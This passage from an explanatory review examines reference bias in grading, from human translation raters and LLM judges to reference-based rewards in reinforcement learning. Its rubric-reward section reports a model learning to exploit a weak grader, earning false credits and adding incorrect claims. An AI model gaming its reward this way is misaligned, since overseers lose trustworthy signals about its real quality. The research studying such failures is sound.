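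The habits of whoever wrote the reference can also affect the grade. For example, people labelling names in a text differ on whether to include "Dr" as part of the name, and the grader treats the reference writer's choice as the correct answer. Some grading prompts also print a score beside the reference, which may bring the candidate's score closer to it. To show that wording or style affects the grade, an experiment has to change it while keeping the meaning the same, and several of the studies below don't do that.

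### A dispute over human graders

Researchers first looked for this effect in people who grade machine translation. Giving these graders a human translation to compare with is convenient because they don't need to know the source language. Fomicheva and Specia (2016) claimed in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation* that graders given a reference are "strongly biased" by it.

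In one experiment, 25 people rated the same 100 machine translations from Chinese into English on a five-point scale. Five saw the Chinese text and no reference. The other 20 worked in four groups of five, and each group compared the machine translations with a different set of human translations. If the choice of reference made no difference, two people with the same reference would agree no more often than two people with different ones.

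| Pairs of graders | Number of pairs | Average κ |
|---|---|---|
| Same reference | 40 | 0.197 |
| Different references | 150 | 0.163 |
| Chinese source only | 10 | 0.190 |

The 99% confidence intervals for the first two rows were only 0.01 either way, so they didn't overlap. Fomicheva and Specia concluded that the reference had biased the graders.

A gap of 0.034 is weak support for the word "strongly", especially since graders with the same reference also agreed poorly. The gap also wouldn't isolate the effect of wording, because four translators can differ in how they understand the Chinese as well as in how they write the English.

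The confidence intervals were also wrong. In *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017) examined the code released with the earlier paper. The code estimated uncertainty from how much the average κ varied between random samples of the data. But it drew only 50 samples, made each one smaller than the full data set, sampled without replacement, and built the interval from too small a part of the resulting spread. After Ma and colleagues corrected these errors, the two intervals overlapped.

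Among individual pairs of graders, κ differed significantly between a same-reference pair and a different-reference pair in 13% of comparisons, and between two same-reference pairs in 12%. Using different references therefore seems to have added almost nothing to the ordinary disagreement between people. Similarly, average ratings varied by 0.76 points between graders with different references, but by as much as 0.97 between graders who shared one.

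This reanalysis removed the evidence for a strong bias but didn't show that there was none, because overlapping intervals don't prove that two numbers are equal. Ma and colleagues therefore ran their own experiment. They hired professional translators to correct each machine translation using only the source text. The corrected version, called a post-edit, should differ from the machine's version only where the machine made a mistake. Crowd workers then scored each machine translation from 0 to 100 twice, once against an ordinary reference and once against its post-edit. A good translation worded unlike the reference would score high against its post-edit but, if wording biases people, low against the reference.

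This hardly ever happened. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.885 on the same 100 Chinese–English translations and at 0.854 on 70 English–Spanish ones. BLEU, computed with the ordinary reference, correlated with the scores based on post-edits at only 0.399 and 0.588.

Only two translations clearly broke the pattern. In one case, the reference contained a mistake. In the other, the English was "A straightforward man", the machine translation was "Un hombre sencillo", and the reference was "Un hombre sincero". "Sencillo" suggests a simple, unaffected man, and "sincero" a sincere one. Both translations are acceptable, so it was unfair to mark the machine translation down, but the graders did so because its meaning differed from the reference's.

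The paper concludes that there was "no significant evidence of reference bias". *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) nevertheless cites it as extending the 2016 finding, but *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal, 2026) describes it correctly.

The post-edit experiment separates wording from content fairly well, because a post-edit keeps the machine's wording wherever the meaning is right. But it could have missed a small bias, because any two sensible ways of scoring translations will correlate highly when some translations are good and others are terrible. A correlation also wouldn't show a penalty that affected every translation equally. A small bias matters more when comparing two very good translations.

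### A claim that machines had caught up

That happened in 2019 at WMT, an annual competition for translation systems. The organisers had two human translations for German to English, so they used one as the reference and entered the other as a competitor. The official graders compared translations with the reference, and they rated a Facebook system as highly as the human translator.

Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation at WMT 2019*, noticed that the machine's output was much closer to the reference than the human competitor's translation was, with BLEU scores of 35.9 and 21.9. He asked two professional translators to compare the versions while looking at the German text, with none of the versions marked as a reference. Both preferred the human competitor's translation to the machine's, one by 46% to 34% of judgments and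 the other by 57% to 35%. They also preferred it to the reference translation. Toral concluded that reference bias seemed to have played a role in the 2019 result.

His data also suggest another explanation. A third evaluator, who knew German well but wasn't a translator, worked under the same conditions and preferred the machine to the human competitor by 66% to 19%. The official graders in 2019 were crowd workers and translation researchers, and few of them may have had a translator's eye. People like that could have favoured the machine without any help from the reference. (One evaluator is thin evidence, but so are two.)

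### Rewriting references that sound translated

BLEU compares only wording, so the style of the reference affects the score. Human translators often keep the word order and vocabulary of the source text, which gives their work a stiff style known as translationese. A machine translation that is just as stiff will share more phrases with such a reference than one in natural German. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, proposed having people rewrite the references to fix this.

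Freitag and colleagues give the example of the headline "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle". The standard German reference follows the English order closely. A paraphrase of it turns the sentence around, so that the problems of Harlem's churches cause the bells to fall silent. When the researchers first asked linguists for paraphrases, they got only minor changes that barely affected the scores. They then asked the linguists to change as much as possible while keeping the meaning, and suggested starting the sentence at a different point, changing its structure and using many synonyms.

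They used the results to score 22 systems from WMT 2019 and checked how well BLEU's ranking of the systems matched the ranking from human ratings. Kendall's τ measures that match. It is 1 if both rankings put every pair of systems in the same order, and 0 if they disagree on as many pairs as they agree on.

| Reference | How accurate people rated it (0–100) | Kendall's τ with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
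| Original WMT translation | 85.3 | 0.72 |
| Paraphrase of the original | 81.8 | 0.79 |
| Second, newly made translation | 86.7 | 0.76 |
| Paraphrase of the second | 80.8 | 0.77 |

Paraphrasing helped in both cases. The 22 systems form 231 pairs, so the rise from 0.72 to 0.79 means about eight more pairs were in the right order, while the rise from 0.76 to 0.77 means about one more.

A more accurate reference wasn't necessarily more useful. A set made from the best-rated of the four versions of each sentence had an accuracy rating of 95.3, but its τ was 0.79, the same as for the first paraphrase alone. Giving BLEU all four versions brought τ back down to 0.75. BLEU counts a phrase as a match if any reference contains it, and most phrases that matched a paraphrase also matched a standard reference, so the stiff standard references still determined the score.

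This experiment comes close to isolating style because the linguists were told to preserve the meaning. Raters still gave the paraphrases lower accuracy ratings, so some meaning may have changed. Freitag and colleagues suspect that part of the drop occurred because raters may find unusual sentence structures harder to check against the source.

### When the machine is better than the reference

By 2024, many references were not the best translations available, although the 2020 proposal was based on the assumption that they were good translations in a poor style. Kim and colleagues examined the WMT competitions of 2022 to 2024, in which annotators marked errors in the human references as well as in the machine translations. In the first two years, a human reference ranked first in five of the six language pairs with data. In 2024, no human reference ranked first in any of the three pairs.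 The reference came second of 15 for Japanese–Chinese and eighth of 15 for English–Spanish, and the two English–German references came sixth and ninth of 19. Depending on the language pair, between 19% and 87% of reference passages contained at least one marked error.

Their benchmark, REBEAL, tests how such errors affect automatic scores. It takes 705 English passages with good human translations into German, Chinese and Korean, and damages those translations in seven ways, such as adding typos or a sentence, or reversing a negation. Five automatic metrics then score the same machine translation, once with the clean reference and once with the damaged one.

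Errors in the reference lowered the scores a lot, even though the translation never changed. Typos in the reference lowered the score from chrF, which compares short strings of characters, by an average of 19.7 points out of 100. A reference in the wrong language lowered it by 40 points. The newer xCOMET-XXL, a neural network trained on human error ratings, scores translations from 0 to 1. Its score fell by 0.33 when the reference had typos and by 0.18 when the reference was in the wrong language.

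Kim and colleagues mostly count these drops in the metrics' favour, because in their main measure a metric fails only if the translation scores higher with the damaged reference than with the clean one. But they also hold that a robust metric should ignore typos in a reference, and a metric that lowers the score by a fifth of the scale is not ignoring them. Someone who wants to know how good the translation is should regard any large change as an error.

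In their most striking result, putting a wrong name in the reference, such as Pablo Picasso in place of Vicente Siso, raised the translation's chrF score in 98% of cases, by an average of 43 points. This is very hard to believe, because changing a name in the reference should remove a match and can't plausibly create 43 points' worth of new ones. The rise was also largest, at 49 points, when the fewest names had changed. This pattern would make sense if the damaged references had been made from the machine translations, because they would then match almost everywhere except in the names. Until someone checks the benchmark's data, it would be unwise to rely on this result, or on the finding that swapped names reversed the order of up to 8 of 36 pairs of systems.

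A test with natural errors is more reassuring about the method but shows less. For English–German in 2024 there were two human references, so Kim and colleagues treated one as a translation and scored it against the other. They kept 288 passages where the first had no marked errors. Its average chrF score was 59.9 where the other reference was also clean and 52.2 where it was flawed. However, a metric that never saw the other reference also gave lower scores in the second group, 0.895 against 0.963, so those passages were probably just harder. (The paper also reports that chrF's correlation with human judgment turned negative in this group. It isn't clear what human judgments could have varied, since every translation in the test had no marked errors.)

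REBEAL doesn't test style. Kim and colleagues left out stylistic errors because the source text doesn't determine whether a stylistic choice is wrong. Their results therefore concern mistakes in the reference, and a stiff but accurate reference might affect the grade quite differently.

Some newer metrics, including COMET, also take the source text as input. Gain and colleagues tested COMET by keeping a good translation fixed and replacing either the source or the reference with a sentence from an unrelated example. For German to English, the average score fell from 0.890 to 0.846 with the wrong source and to 0.428 with the wrong reference. Across all the language pairs, the wrong reference had more than ten times the effect of the wrong source. Like the grader that was given both a news article and a reference summary, COMET evidently relies on the reference even when it has the source text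 to check against. The replacements changed both style and content, so this result can't separate their effects either.

### What one changed spelling costs

The clearest separation of wording from content comes from Nayeem and Rafiei (2026). In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, they took answers that matched a benchmark's reference and changed only the spelling, date format or time format, such as "color" to "colour" or "April 21, 2025" to "21 April 2025". They discarded changes that affected a name, such as the brand Flavor-Aid.

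On TruthfulQA, this left 33 pairs of answers, 28 of which differed only in spelling. The average BLEU similarity to the closest correct reference fell from 97.0 to 69.2, and ROUGE-1 fell from 100 to 88.9.

BLEU falls further because it counts phrases as well as single words, and one changed word spoils every phrase that contains it. Take a ten-word answer that is identical to the reference except for the fifth word. Nine of its ten words match, but only seven of its nine two-word phrases, five of its eight three-word phrases and three of its seven four-word phrases. With equal weights, that gives

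BLEU = (9/10 × 7/9 × 5/8 × 3/7)^(1/4) ≈ 0.66

So a spelling difference in one word out of ten costs about a third of the score.

Whether this affects the final grade depends on the rule that turns similarity into a verdict. TruthfulQA supplies both correct and incorrect reference answers, and its BLEU rule passes a candidate if

max similarity to a correct reference > max similarity to an incorrect reference

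Changing "color" to "colour" usually lowers the similarity scores for both the correct and incorrect sides, or leaves the correct side well ahead. The pass rate stayed at 97.0% after the changes. But if a developer used the similarity score as a training reward, the model would lose 27.7 points.

DROP, a reading comprehension benchmark, is stricter. Its exact-match score fell from 100% to 33.3% on 12 pairs of answers, and its other official score, an F1 based on shared words, fell to 77.2%. Date changes didn't affect the F1, because "21 April 2025" contains the same words as "April 21, 2025". Spelling changes lowered it by an average of 45.7 points, because one word is a large share of a very short answer.

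These are small samples that Nayeem and Rafiei picked to contain such variants, so they don't show how often real models lose marks this way. Only 7.6% of TruthfulQA's questions contain any of the spellings, dates, times or units they looked for. A large language model would also probably not treat "colour" as a different word. Rewording can still affect the grades smaller models give, though, since CAP scored equivalent answers somewhat lower than exact copies of the reference.

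### Changing whose labels count as correct

Unlike spelling, some habits in a reference are hidden from outsiders because they come from how people produced it. Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026) had unusually good records for studying these habits in *Same Output, Different Gold*. Their benchmark tests whether a system can find personal information, such as names and phone numbers, in customer-service texts in six languages. Two annotators had independently labelled almost every text. The company then shipped one set of labels as the official reference, and an expert relabelled a sample from scratch.

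For the 2,628 texts in the sample, Kulshreshtha and colleagues could treat one annotator's labels as a system's output and grade them against either reference. They used F1 and counted a label as a match only if its start, end and type all agreed.

| Output being graded | Score against shipped labels | Score against expert's labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 91.62 | 86.67 | 4.95 |
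| Annotator B | 88.79 | 86.79 | 2.00 |
| A's lead over B | 2.83 | −0.12 | 2.95 |

Annotator A is clearly ahead of B with the shipped labels but level with B according to the expert. A change like this could decide which AI system ranks first in a benchmark. In Hindi, A's score changed by 7.55 points, and its lead of 3.97 over B became a deficit of 1.30, which was within the margin of error.

The cause was an undocumented rule. When the two annotators disagreed and no third person reviewed the text, the company's software kept A's version 98.7% of the time. A's labels were therefore identical to the shipped ones on 83.4% of the texts, and B's on 76.1%. The expert's labels matched A's and B's equally often, on 70.5% of the texts. Much of A's lead came from grading A's labels against shipped labels that the software had copied from A.

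This makes it hard to tell how much of A's lead is due to its habits and how much to copying. Another system that labels names the way A does would also benefit from the habits, but only A could benefit from the copying. Kulshreshtha and colleagues tried to remove the effect of copying by keeping only texts where the shipped labels differed from both annotators'. On the 135 texts left, A's lead was −0.09, with a margin of about 4.5 points either way, which is too wide to show whether A was ahead or behind.

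The study also doesn't fully separate style from content. Its authors attribute most of the disagreement to where labels start and end, such as whether a country code is part of a phone number. When two annotators marked the same stretch of text, they agreed on its type at least 95.6% of the time. But the matching rule counts a name labelled without its "Dr" as a failure to match, just like a name missed altogether. The authors acknowledge that they can't tell a shifted boundary from a missed item. They also graded people's labels instead of a model's, so the size of the effect on AI systems is unknown.

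### A score printed beside the reference

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied the effect of giving the reference a score other than 5 in a prompt like Prometheus's. While grading a financial advice assistant, they had noticed that adding one sample answer worth 4 points changed the scores of unrelated answers.

The experiment used 2,780 responses from BiGGen Bench and 2,001 from FLASK, all of which people had already scored. Both datasets come with reference answers worth a score of 5. To add references worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 for each question, either GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o wrote an answer to fit the rubric's description of each score, and the other model checked that it did. Five language models then graded the responses, either with no reference or with one of these references and its score.

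Adding a reference worth 5 changed a large share of the scores compared with having no reference:

| Grader | BiGGen Bench scores changed | FLASK scores changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.5% | 45.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.0% | 45.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.6% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.5% | 40.5% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 35.4% | 48.6% |

For comparison, listing the rubric's scores from 5 down to 1 instead of from 1 up to 5 changed about 23% of GPT-4o's scores.

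Li and colleagues include these figures in their evidence of bias, but some of the changed scores may have become more accurate. References with the full mark of 5 brought the graders closer to human scores. On FLASK, GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores was 0.553 without a reference and 0.634 with a full-mark one, though the second figure uses the majority of three gradings, which may account for some of the gain. The table also doesn't isolate the effect of the printed score, because the graders saw either no reference or a reference with its score.

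References with scores below 5 give better evidence of how the reference's score affects the grade. When the reference had a score from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models tended to give the candidates a similar score. A reference with a score of 2 therefore led to more 2s, even though the candidates hadn't changed and the rubric still described what each score required. The grades didn't cluster this way when the reference had a score of 5.

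The reference's text changed along with its score, so the experiment can't show whether the graders copied the score, as the audio graders had copied wrong emotion labels. A reference worth 2 was a weak answer, and the grader may have given a candidate 2 because the two texts had similar faults. Printing different scores beside the same text would isolate the effect of the score, but the experiment has no such condition. It also doesn't isolate the effect of style, because the weaker references differed from the stronger ones in content as well as style.

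Li and colleagues recommend using only full-mark references in prompts that ask for a score. In their results, references worth 5 gave the best agreement with people and didn't pull the scores towards one value, which supports the recommendation whether the graders were following the reference's score or its text. A candidate answer can still lose marks for being worded differently from a full-mark reference, and these results don't show how often that happens.

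## What a model learns when the reference sets its reward

An unfair grade on a benchmark gives a model the wrong score but doesn't change the model. When grades are used as rewards, training makes answers with high grades more likely, so the model gradually learns to give the kinds of answers the grader scores highly. The harm depends largely on whether the grader's errors are random or repeatedly affect the same kinds of answers.

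### Errors that fall at random

Let p be the share of the model's answers that are correct, a the grader's false acceptance rate and b its false rejection rate. If an accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, correct answers earn 1 − b on average and wrong answers earn a. The average reward is

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p

The imaginary grader in the first section had a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, and 80% of the answers it graded were correct. The formula gives 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.78, which matches the 78 answers out of 100 that it passed.

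The factor 1 − a − b is the average difference in reward between a correct answer and a wrong one. It is 1 for a perfect grader, 0.6 for this one and 0 for a grader that tosses a coin. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out how this factor affects training with GRPO. While it is above zero, the model becomes more likely to answer correctly, and the grader's errors only slow this down. At zero the model learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse.

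They tested this by training a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, to write Python programs while adding random errors to its rewards. Accuracy on new problems rose when the factor was positive and fell when it was negative. Their theory also predicts that, with unlimited training, a model trained on noisy rewards will become as accurate as one trained on clean rewards, but these runs made only two passes through the data.

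A developer who knows a and b can correct for random errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) does this by subtracting a from each reward and dividing by 1 − a − b. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, a reward of 1 becomes about 1.29 and a reward of 0 becomes about −0.14. On average, correct answers then earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, as they would with a perfect grader. A second version adjusts the training step instead of the reward. In maths training with random errors at these rates, both versions beat uncorrected training and came close to training with error-free rewards.

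### Errors that keep falling on the same answers

Suppose a question has two correct answers, and the reference lists only one. The model gives the listed answer 20% of the time, the unlisted correct answer 60% of the time and a wrong answer 20% of the time. If the grader gives a reward of 1 to the listed answer and 0 to anything else, the average reward is 0.2. The listed answer scores 0.8 above that average, so training reinforces it. The unlisted correct answer and the wrong answer both score 0.2 below it, so training discourages both.

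This grader rejects 75% of the correct answers. Another grader might reject 75% of them at random. Both have a = 0 and b = 0.75, and the average reward is 0.2 in both cases, but they teach the model different things:

| Answer | Share of the model's answers | Reward relative to average, random rejections | Reward relative to average, only the listed answer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed, correct | 20% | +0.05 | +0.8 |
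| Unlisted, correct | 60% | +0.05 | −0.2 |
| Wrong | 20% | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Random rejections leave a weak signal that still favours both correct answers. The reference produces a strong signal against the correct answer that the model gives most often, which is the one it doesn't list. The model gives this unlisted answer three times as often as the wrong one, so training discourages it three times as often. In the simplest version of the algorithm, where each answer has its own adjustable score, the first update makes the wrong answer very slightly more probable because the unlisted answer's score drops so much further.

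With enough training, this model would still answer correctly, since it would always give the listed answer. However, its answers would lose variety. That hardly matters for "Name three cities in Europe", but in a summary or a review, the model can omit true and useful content because the reference writer did.

A perfect grader would also reduce the variety of correct answers. In the mathematical model that Rad and colleagues use for GRPO, the most common correct answer at the start eventually replaces the other correct ones. Here that would be the unlisted answer, but grading against the reference causes the listed answer to replace it instead.

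A real reward seldom looks for one exact answer. What it encourages depends on how it compares the model's output with the reference.

### Matching key phrases

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, designed a reward called RLVRR for open-ended requests, where no single answer is right. Before training, a language model lists the key points that an answer should cover, and for each point it picks phrases of one or two words from the reference. These phrases make up about 15% of the reference text. During training, a program looks for them in the model's answer and scores each key point as

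longest common subsequence ÷ length of the longer phrase list

One list contains the phrases found in the reference and the other contains those found in the answer, both in order and with repeats. Their longest common subsequence is the longest series of phrases that appears in both lists in the same order, with gaps allowed. The content reward is the average score over all key points. With three references, the program takes the best score for each point. The other half of the reward comes from short programs that check whether the answer resembles the reference in length, formatting and similar features.

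In the library story, the reference was "The council will close the Mill Road library to save £200,000 a year." If the phrases are "close", "Mill Road" and "£200,000", and they all belong to one key point, three possible answers score as follows:

| Answer | Phrases found | Content score |
|---|---|---|
| To save £200,000 a year, the council will shut the Mill Road library. | £200,000, Mill Road | 1/3 |
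| The council will not close the Mill Road library, which costs £200,000 a year. | close, Mill Road, £200,000 | 3/3 |
| The reference sentence, written twice | close, Mill Road, £200,000, and all three again | 3/6 |

The true paraphrase gets the lowest score and the false sentence gets full marks. The reward is highest for an answer that uses the reference's phrases in the same order and equally often, and has a similar length and format. The false sentence scores no higher than the reference itself, so the reward doesn't necessarily teach the model to write falsehoods, but it doesn't discourage this one.

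Dividing by the longer list keeps the model from adding too many phrases. When Jiang and colleagues instead rewarded the share of phrases that appeared anywhere in the answer, the model learned to write excessively long answers to include more of them. It averaged 17.8 on five open-ended benchmarks, compared with 31.1 for the full method.

The full method did well against the alternatives. All of these scores are for Qwen2.5-3B on the same five benchmarks:

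| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 9.6 |
| Imitating 10,000 reference answers | 26.7 |
| Imitating 100,000 reference answers | 30.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, BLEU as reward | 23.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, separate reward model | 28.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, RLVRR | 31.1 |

BLEU, which compares the whole wording, did worse than imitating the same number of references, so leaving most of the wording free evidently helped. The choice of phrases mattered less than one might expect. Picking 15% of the words at random still gave 27.0, while dropping the content reward altogether gave 18.1.

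Jiang and colleagues also checked whether the reward had made the model repetitive. Its five answers to the same prompt differed from one another about as much as the standard chat version's did. This suggests that the wording stayed varied, but it doesn't show whether all five answers omitted true points that the references also omitted.

### Choosing the better of two answers

A language model can compare meanings, so it should recognise the paraphrase about the library as correct. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used language-model graders to train two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Qwen2.5-7B. DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model, wrote the reference answers to 60,000 varied instructions.

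Each model first learned to imitate the references. It then wrote five answers to each instruction and graded them itself by comparing every pair alongside the reference. The best and worst answers became a training pair for direct preference optimization (DPO), an algorithm that made the best answer more probable relative to the worst.

The grader is prompted to choose the answer that follows the instruction better and to check facts against the reference. Under the same prompt, content that "goes beyond what is present in the Reference Output should be discouraged". A grader that follows this prompt will pick an answer that carries out the instruction, agrees with the reference and adds little to it. A summary of the library story that includes the true vote count could lose to one that leaves it out.

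Shi and colleagues report scores on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard:

| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then grading by ROUGE overlap | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| Then grading without a reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Then grading with a reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |

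Grading with the reference raised scores by 16.5 to 21.2 points above imitation. Grading without it produced most of that gain, 11.6 to 16.3 points, and the reference added another 2.3 to 5.6. The smallest of these additions, 2.3 points for Qwen on Arena-Hard, is within the margins of error.

Language models also grade both benchmarks, by comparing each answer with one from GPT-4. So the scores show that these graders rate the new answers higher, not necessarily that the answers are better. The graders also rate DeepSeek-V3's own answers highly (84.8 on AlpacaEval and 94.9 on Arena-Hard), so a model that learns to resemble it may benefit from its style as well as its content.

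The measured benefit of the reference also varies by benchmark, so it is hard to say how much the reference helped. When Shi and colleagues repeated the Llama training with references from the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the model trained by grading with the reference outscored the one trained by grading without it by 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard.

There is better evidence that the reference improves the grading itself. Eleven graders were tested on five sets of answers that people had already compared. They agreed with the human choice 79.1% of the time with this prompt and a reference, and 73.7% of the time with the researchers' own prompt for grading without one. Both models also made large training gains on coding and maths. On creative tasks, the gain was smaller for Qwen but still considerable for Llama.

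### Checking only the final answer

For questions with a fixed result, the reward usually depends only on the final answer, so any response that ends with the answer in the key, in a form the checker recognises, gets the highest reward.

Checkers often miss correct answers in unfamiliar forms. Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026), in *AutoVerifier*, compare several on four test sets:

| Checker | Average accuracy |
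|---|---|
| Exact match | 57.4% |
| Math-Verify, which applies fixed rules such as symbolic equality | 65.8% |
| CompassVerifier-32B, a trained language model | 89.4% |
| AutoVerifier, which combines rules with a language model | 93.1% |

These figures combine false rejections and false acceptances. Exact match accepts only answers identical to the reference, so nearly all its errors should be false rejections. On VerifyBench, one of the four sets, it was wrong 49% of the time, so about half of its verdicts were false rejections. The test sets may be harder than ordinary training questions, and some of their cases are debatable. For example, 1 + 3.14 is wrong if the answer must be exactly 1 + π, but fine if it should be rounded.

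*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) gives a better idea of what happens in training data. Zhu and Kang re-examined a set of maths answers that earlier researchers had collected as wrong, and removed 16.4% because they matched a correct answer. Some problems had several valid answers, but the key gave only one. In other cases, the checker had failed to recognise the key's answer in a different form.

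So roughly one rejection in six was a mistake, though the true share may be lower, because GPT-5 Pro listed the valid answers and any errors it made could have removed some wrong answers. This share differs from the false rejection rate, which also depends on how many correct answers the checker accepted.

### Training on a wrong answer key

The earlier researchers had collected those wrong answers to use as a deliberately false answer key. They reported that training with it gave results within 5% of training with the true key. Zhu and Kang argue that the correct answers in the false key had helped. They retrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the 12,769 problems left after the cleanup.

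When a question's key is wrong, the checker rejects every correct answer, so b = 1 and the factor 1 − a − b becomes −a. The damage depends on how often the model's wrong answers match the key. Here they matched often because the key's false answers came from the same model. Its average reward during training was 149% higher with the false key than with the true one, since repeating its old mistakes was easier than solving the problems.

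Accuracy was 9.0% lower than with the true key on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, and 10.0% and 8.5% lower on two sets of competition problems. The model still did better than before training when it had one attempt at each problem. It did no better than a model rewarded for putting any answer in a box, so it had probably learned the format and little else. With several attempts, it solved fewer problems than before training.

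A key of random answers did even more damage, leaving the model 6.7% to 27.8% less accurate than before training. The model rarely matches a random answer, but each match can cause a large update because GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group's average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A single match among 16 answers counts as +3.9, while each match counts as only +1 when half the group matches. These large updates may explain part of the damage, though this is a guess.

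Smaller error rates did less harm. With 10% of the key wrong, accuracy was 1.5% lower than with a clean key, which hardly justifies the word "destructive" in the title. With 50% wrong, Zhu and Kang tried five newer training algorithms, and all scored 3.1% to 7.3% below ordinary GRPO with a clean key. One of the five, the second correction from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, didn't help consistently even though they supplied the true error rate. That correction assumes random errors, whereas a wrong key rejects the same correct answer every time.

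The same distinction probably explains another result that Zhu and Kang dispute. They report that an earlier study flipped up to 40% of the rewards at random and still found large improvements. With a = b = 0.4, the factor is 0.2, which is small but positive, so the formula predicts slow learning.

Human mistakes in an answer key do similar harm. Zhu and Kang took 600 questions from the training set of BIRD, a database-query benchmark, and corrected 372 of them, a higher error rate than in most answer keys. They then trained five models on the original and corrected versions and tested them on a separately corrected set. Those trained on the original version were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate.

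### Credit for a partial match

False acceptances can also become more common during training, because a model can learn which wrong answers the grader accepts. In the formula, the average reward rises when either p or a rises.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) measured this on medical and science questions. Its rubrics come from a collection that a language model generated from reference answers, so each rubric is roughly a reference broken into separate criteria. A grader checks an answer against each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets.

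The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they examined the criteria the grader had newly credited since the previous check. They counted a credit as false if three frontier models all judged that the answer didn't meet the criterion.

| Training grader | Subject | False share of new credits |
|---|---|---|
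| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Mahmoud and colleagues call this share the exploitation rate, but some of it may not be exploitation. An error-prone grader will credit some criteria by accident, and such errors will make up more of the new credits once the model stops making real progress. The training reward is stronger evidence of exploitation. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, it kept rising after the frontier models' scores had levelled off, so the model was probably learning to satisfy that grader in particular.

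They sorted 53,447 false credits into three types. The examples below apply those types to the library story.

| Type of false credit | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a criterion counts as the whole | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the closure and the saving, but the answer gives only the closure |
| Something unsaid counts as said | 34.6% | The criterion asks why the library will close, but the answer mentions only that the council's budget is tight |
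| A loose match counts as an exact one | 29.4% | The criterion asks how much the council will save, but the answer discusses the cost of libraries |

The most common error, at 32.9% of all cases, was giving credit when an answer met only one of two things that a criterion required together. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. This kind of reward is highest for an answer that touches on every criterion, and a weak grader often accepts a brief or vague mention.

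The incentive to cover too much remained even with better grading. The three frontier models compared answers from the original model with answers from the same model after medical training with the stronger grader. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when they could see the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when they couldn't. On a scale of 1 to 7, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

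A likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward inclusion. In a sample of 500 questions, 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and 8.6% was on avoiding errors or unwanted content. A list drawn from a reference can easily include what a good answer should contain, but it can't cover every false statement a model might add. These rubrics therefore push answers to be longer, while the prompt used by Shi and colleagues pushes them to be shorter, because it penalises additions whether or not they are true.

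Some of the reversal may come from the prompt the frontier models were given for grading without a rubric. It included an instruction to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer list with several mistakes, which favours the original model's shorter answers. But Mahmoud and colleagues also counted the claims in the answers, and found that the number of incorrect claims rose during training as the answers grew longer.

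## Checking against the evidence and treating the reference as incomplete

A reference alone can't show whether a point it doesn't mention is true. A developer can warn the grader that the reference is incomplete, add the missing content to the reference, or have the grader check unmatched points against the evidence. A warning discourages the grader from automatically rejecting unmatched points, and a longer reference makes them rarer, but the grader has to check a particular point to find out whether it is true.

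### Telling the grader that the reference is incomplete

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) include such a warning in the training method they describe in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They collected about 40,000 medical and science questions with reference answers, and had a language model write a rubric for each question, averaging 7.5 criteria. In the prompt, they describe the reference as "an ideal response but not necessarily exhaustive" and tell the model to use it only as guidance. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then grades answers by the rubric, and its grades become the training reward.

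Only the rubric writer gets the warning. The grader sees neither the warning nor the reference. The warning can therefore affect which criteria the rubric contains, but not how the grader treats a true point that no criterion covers.

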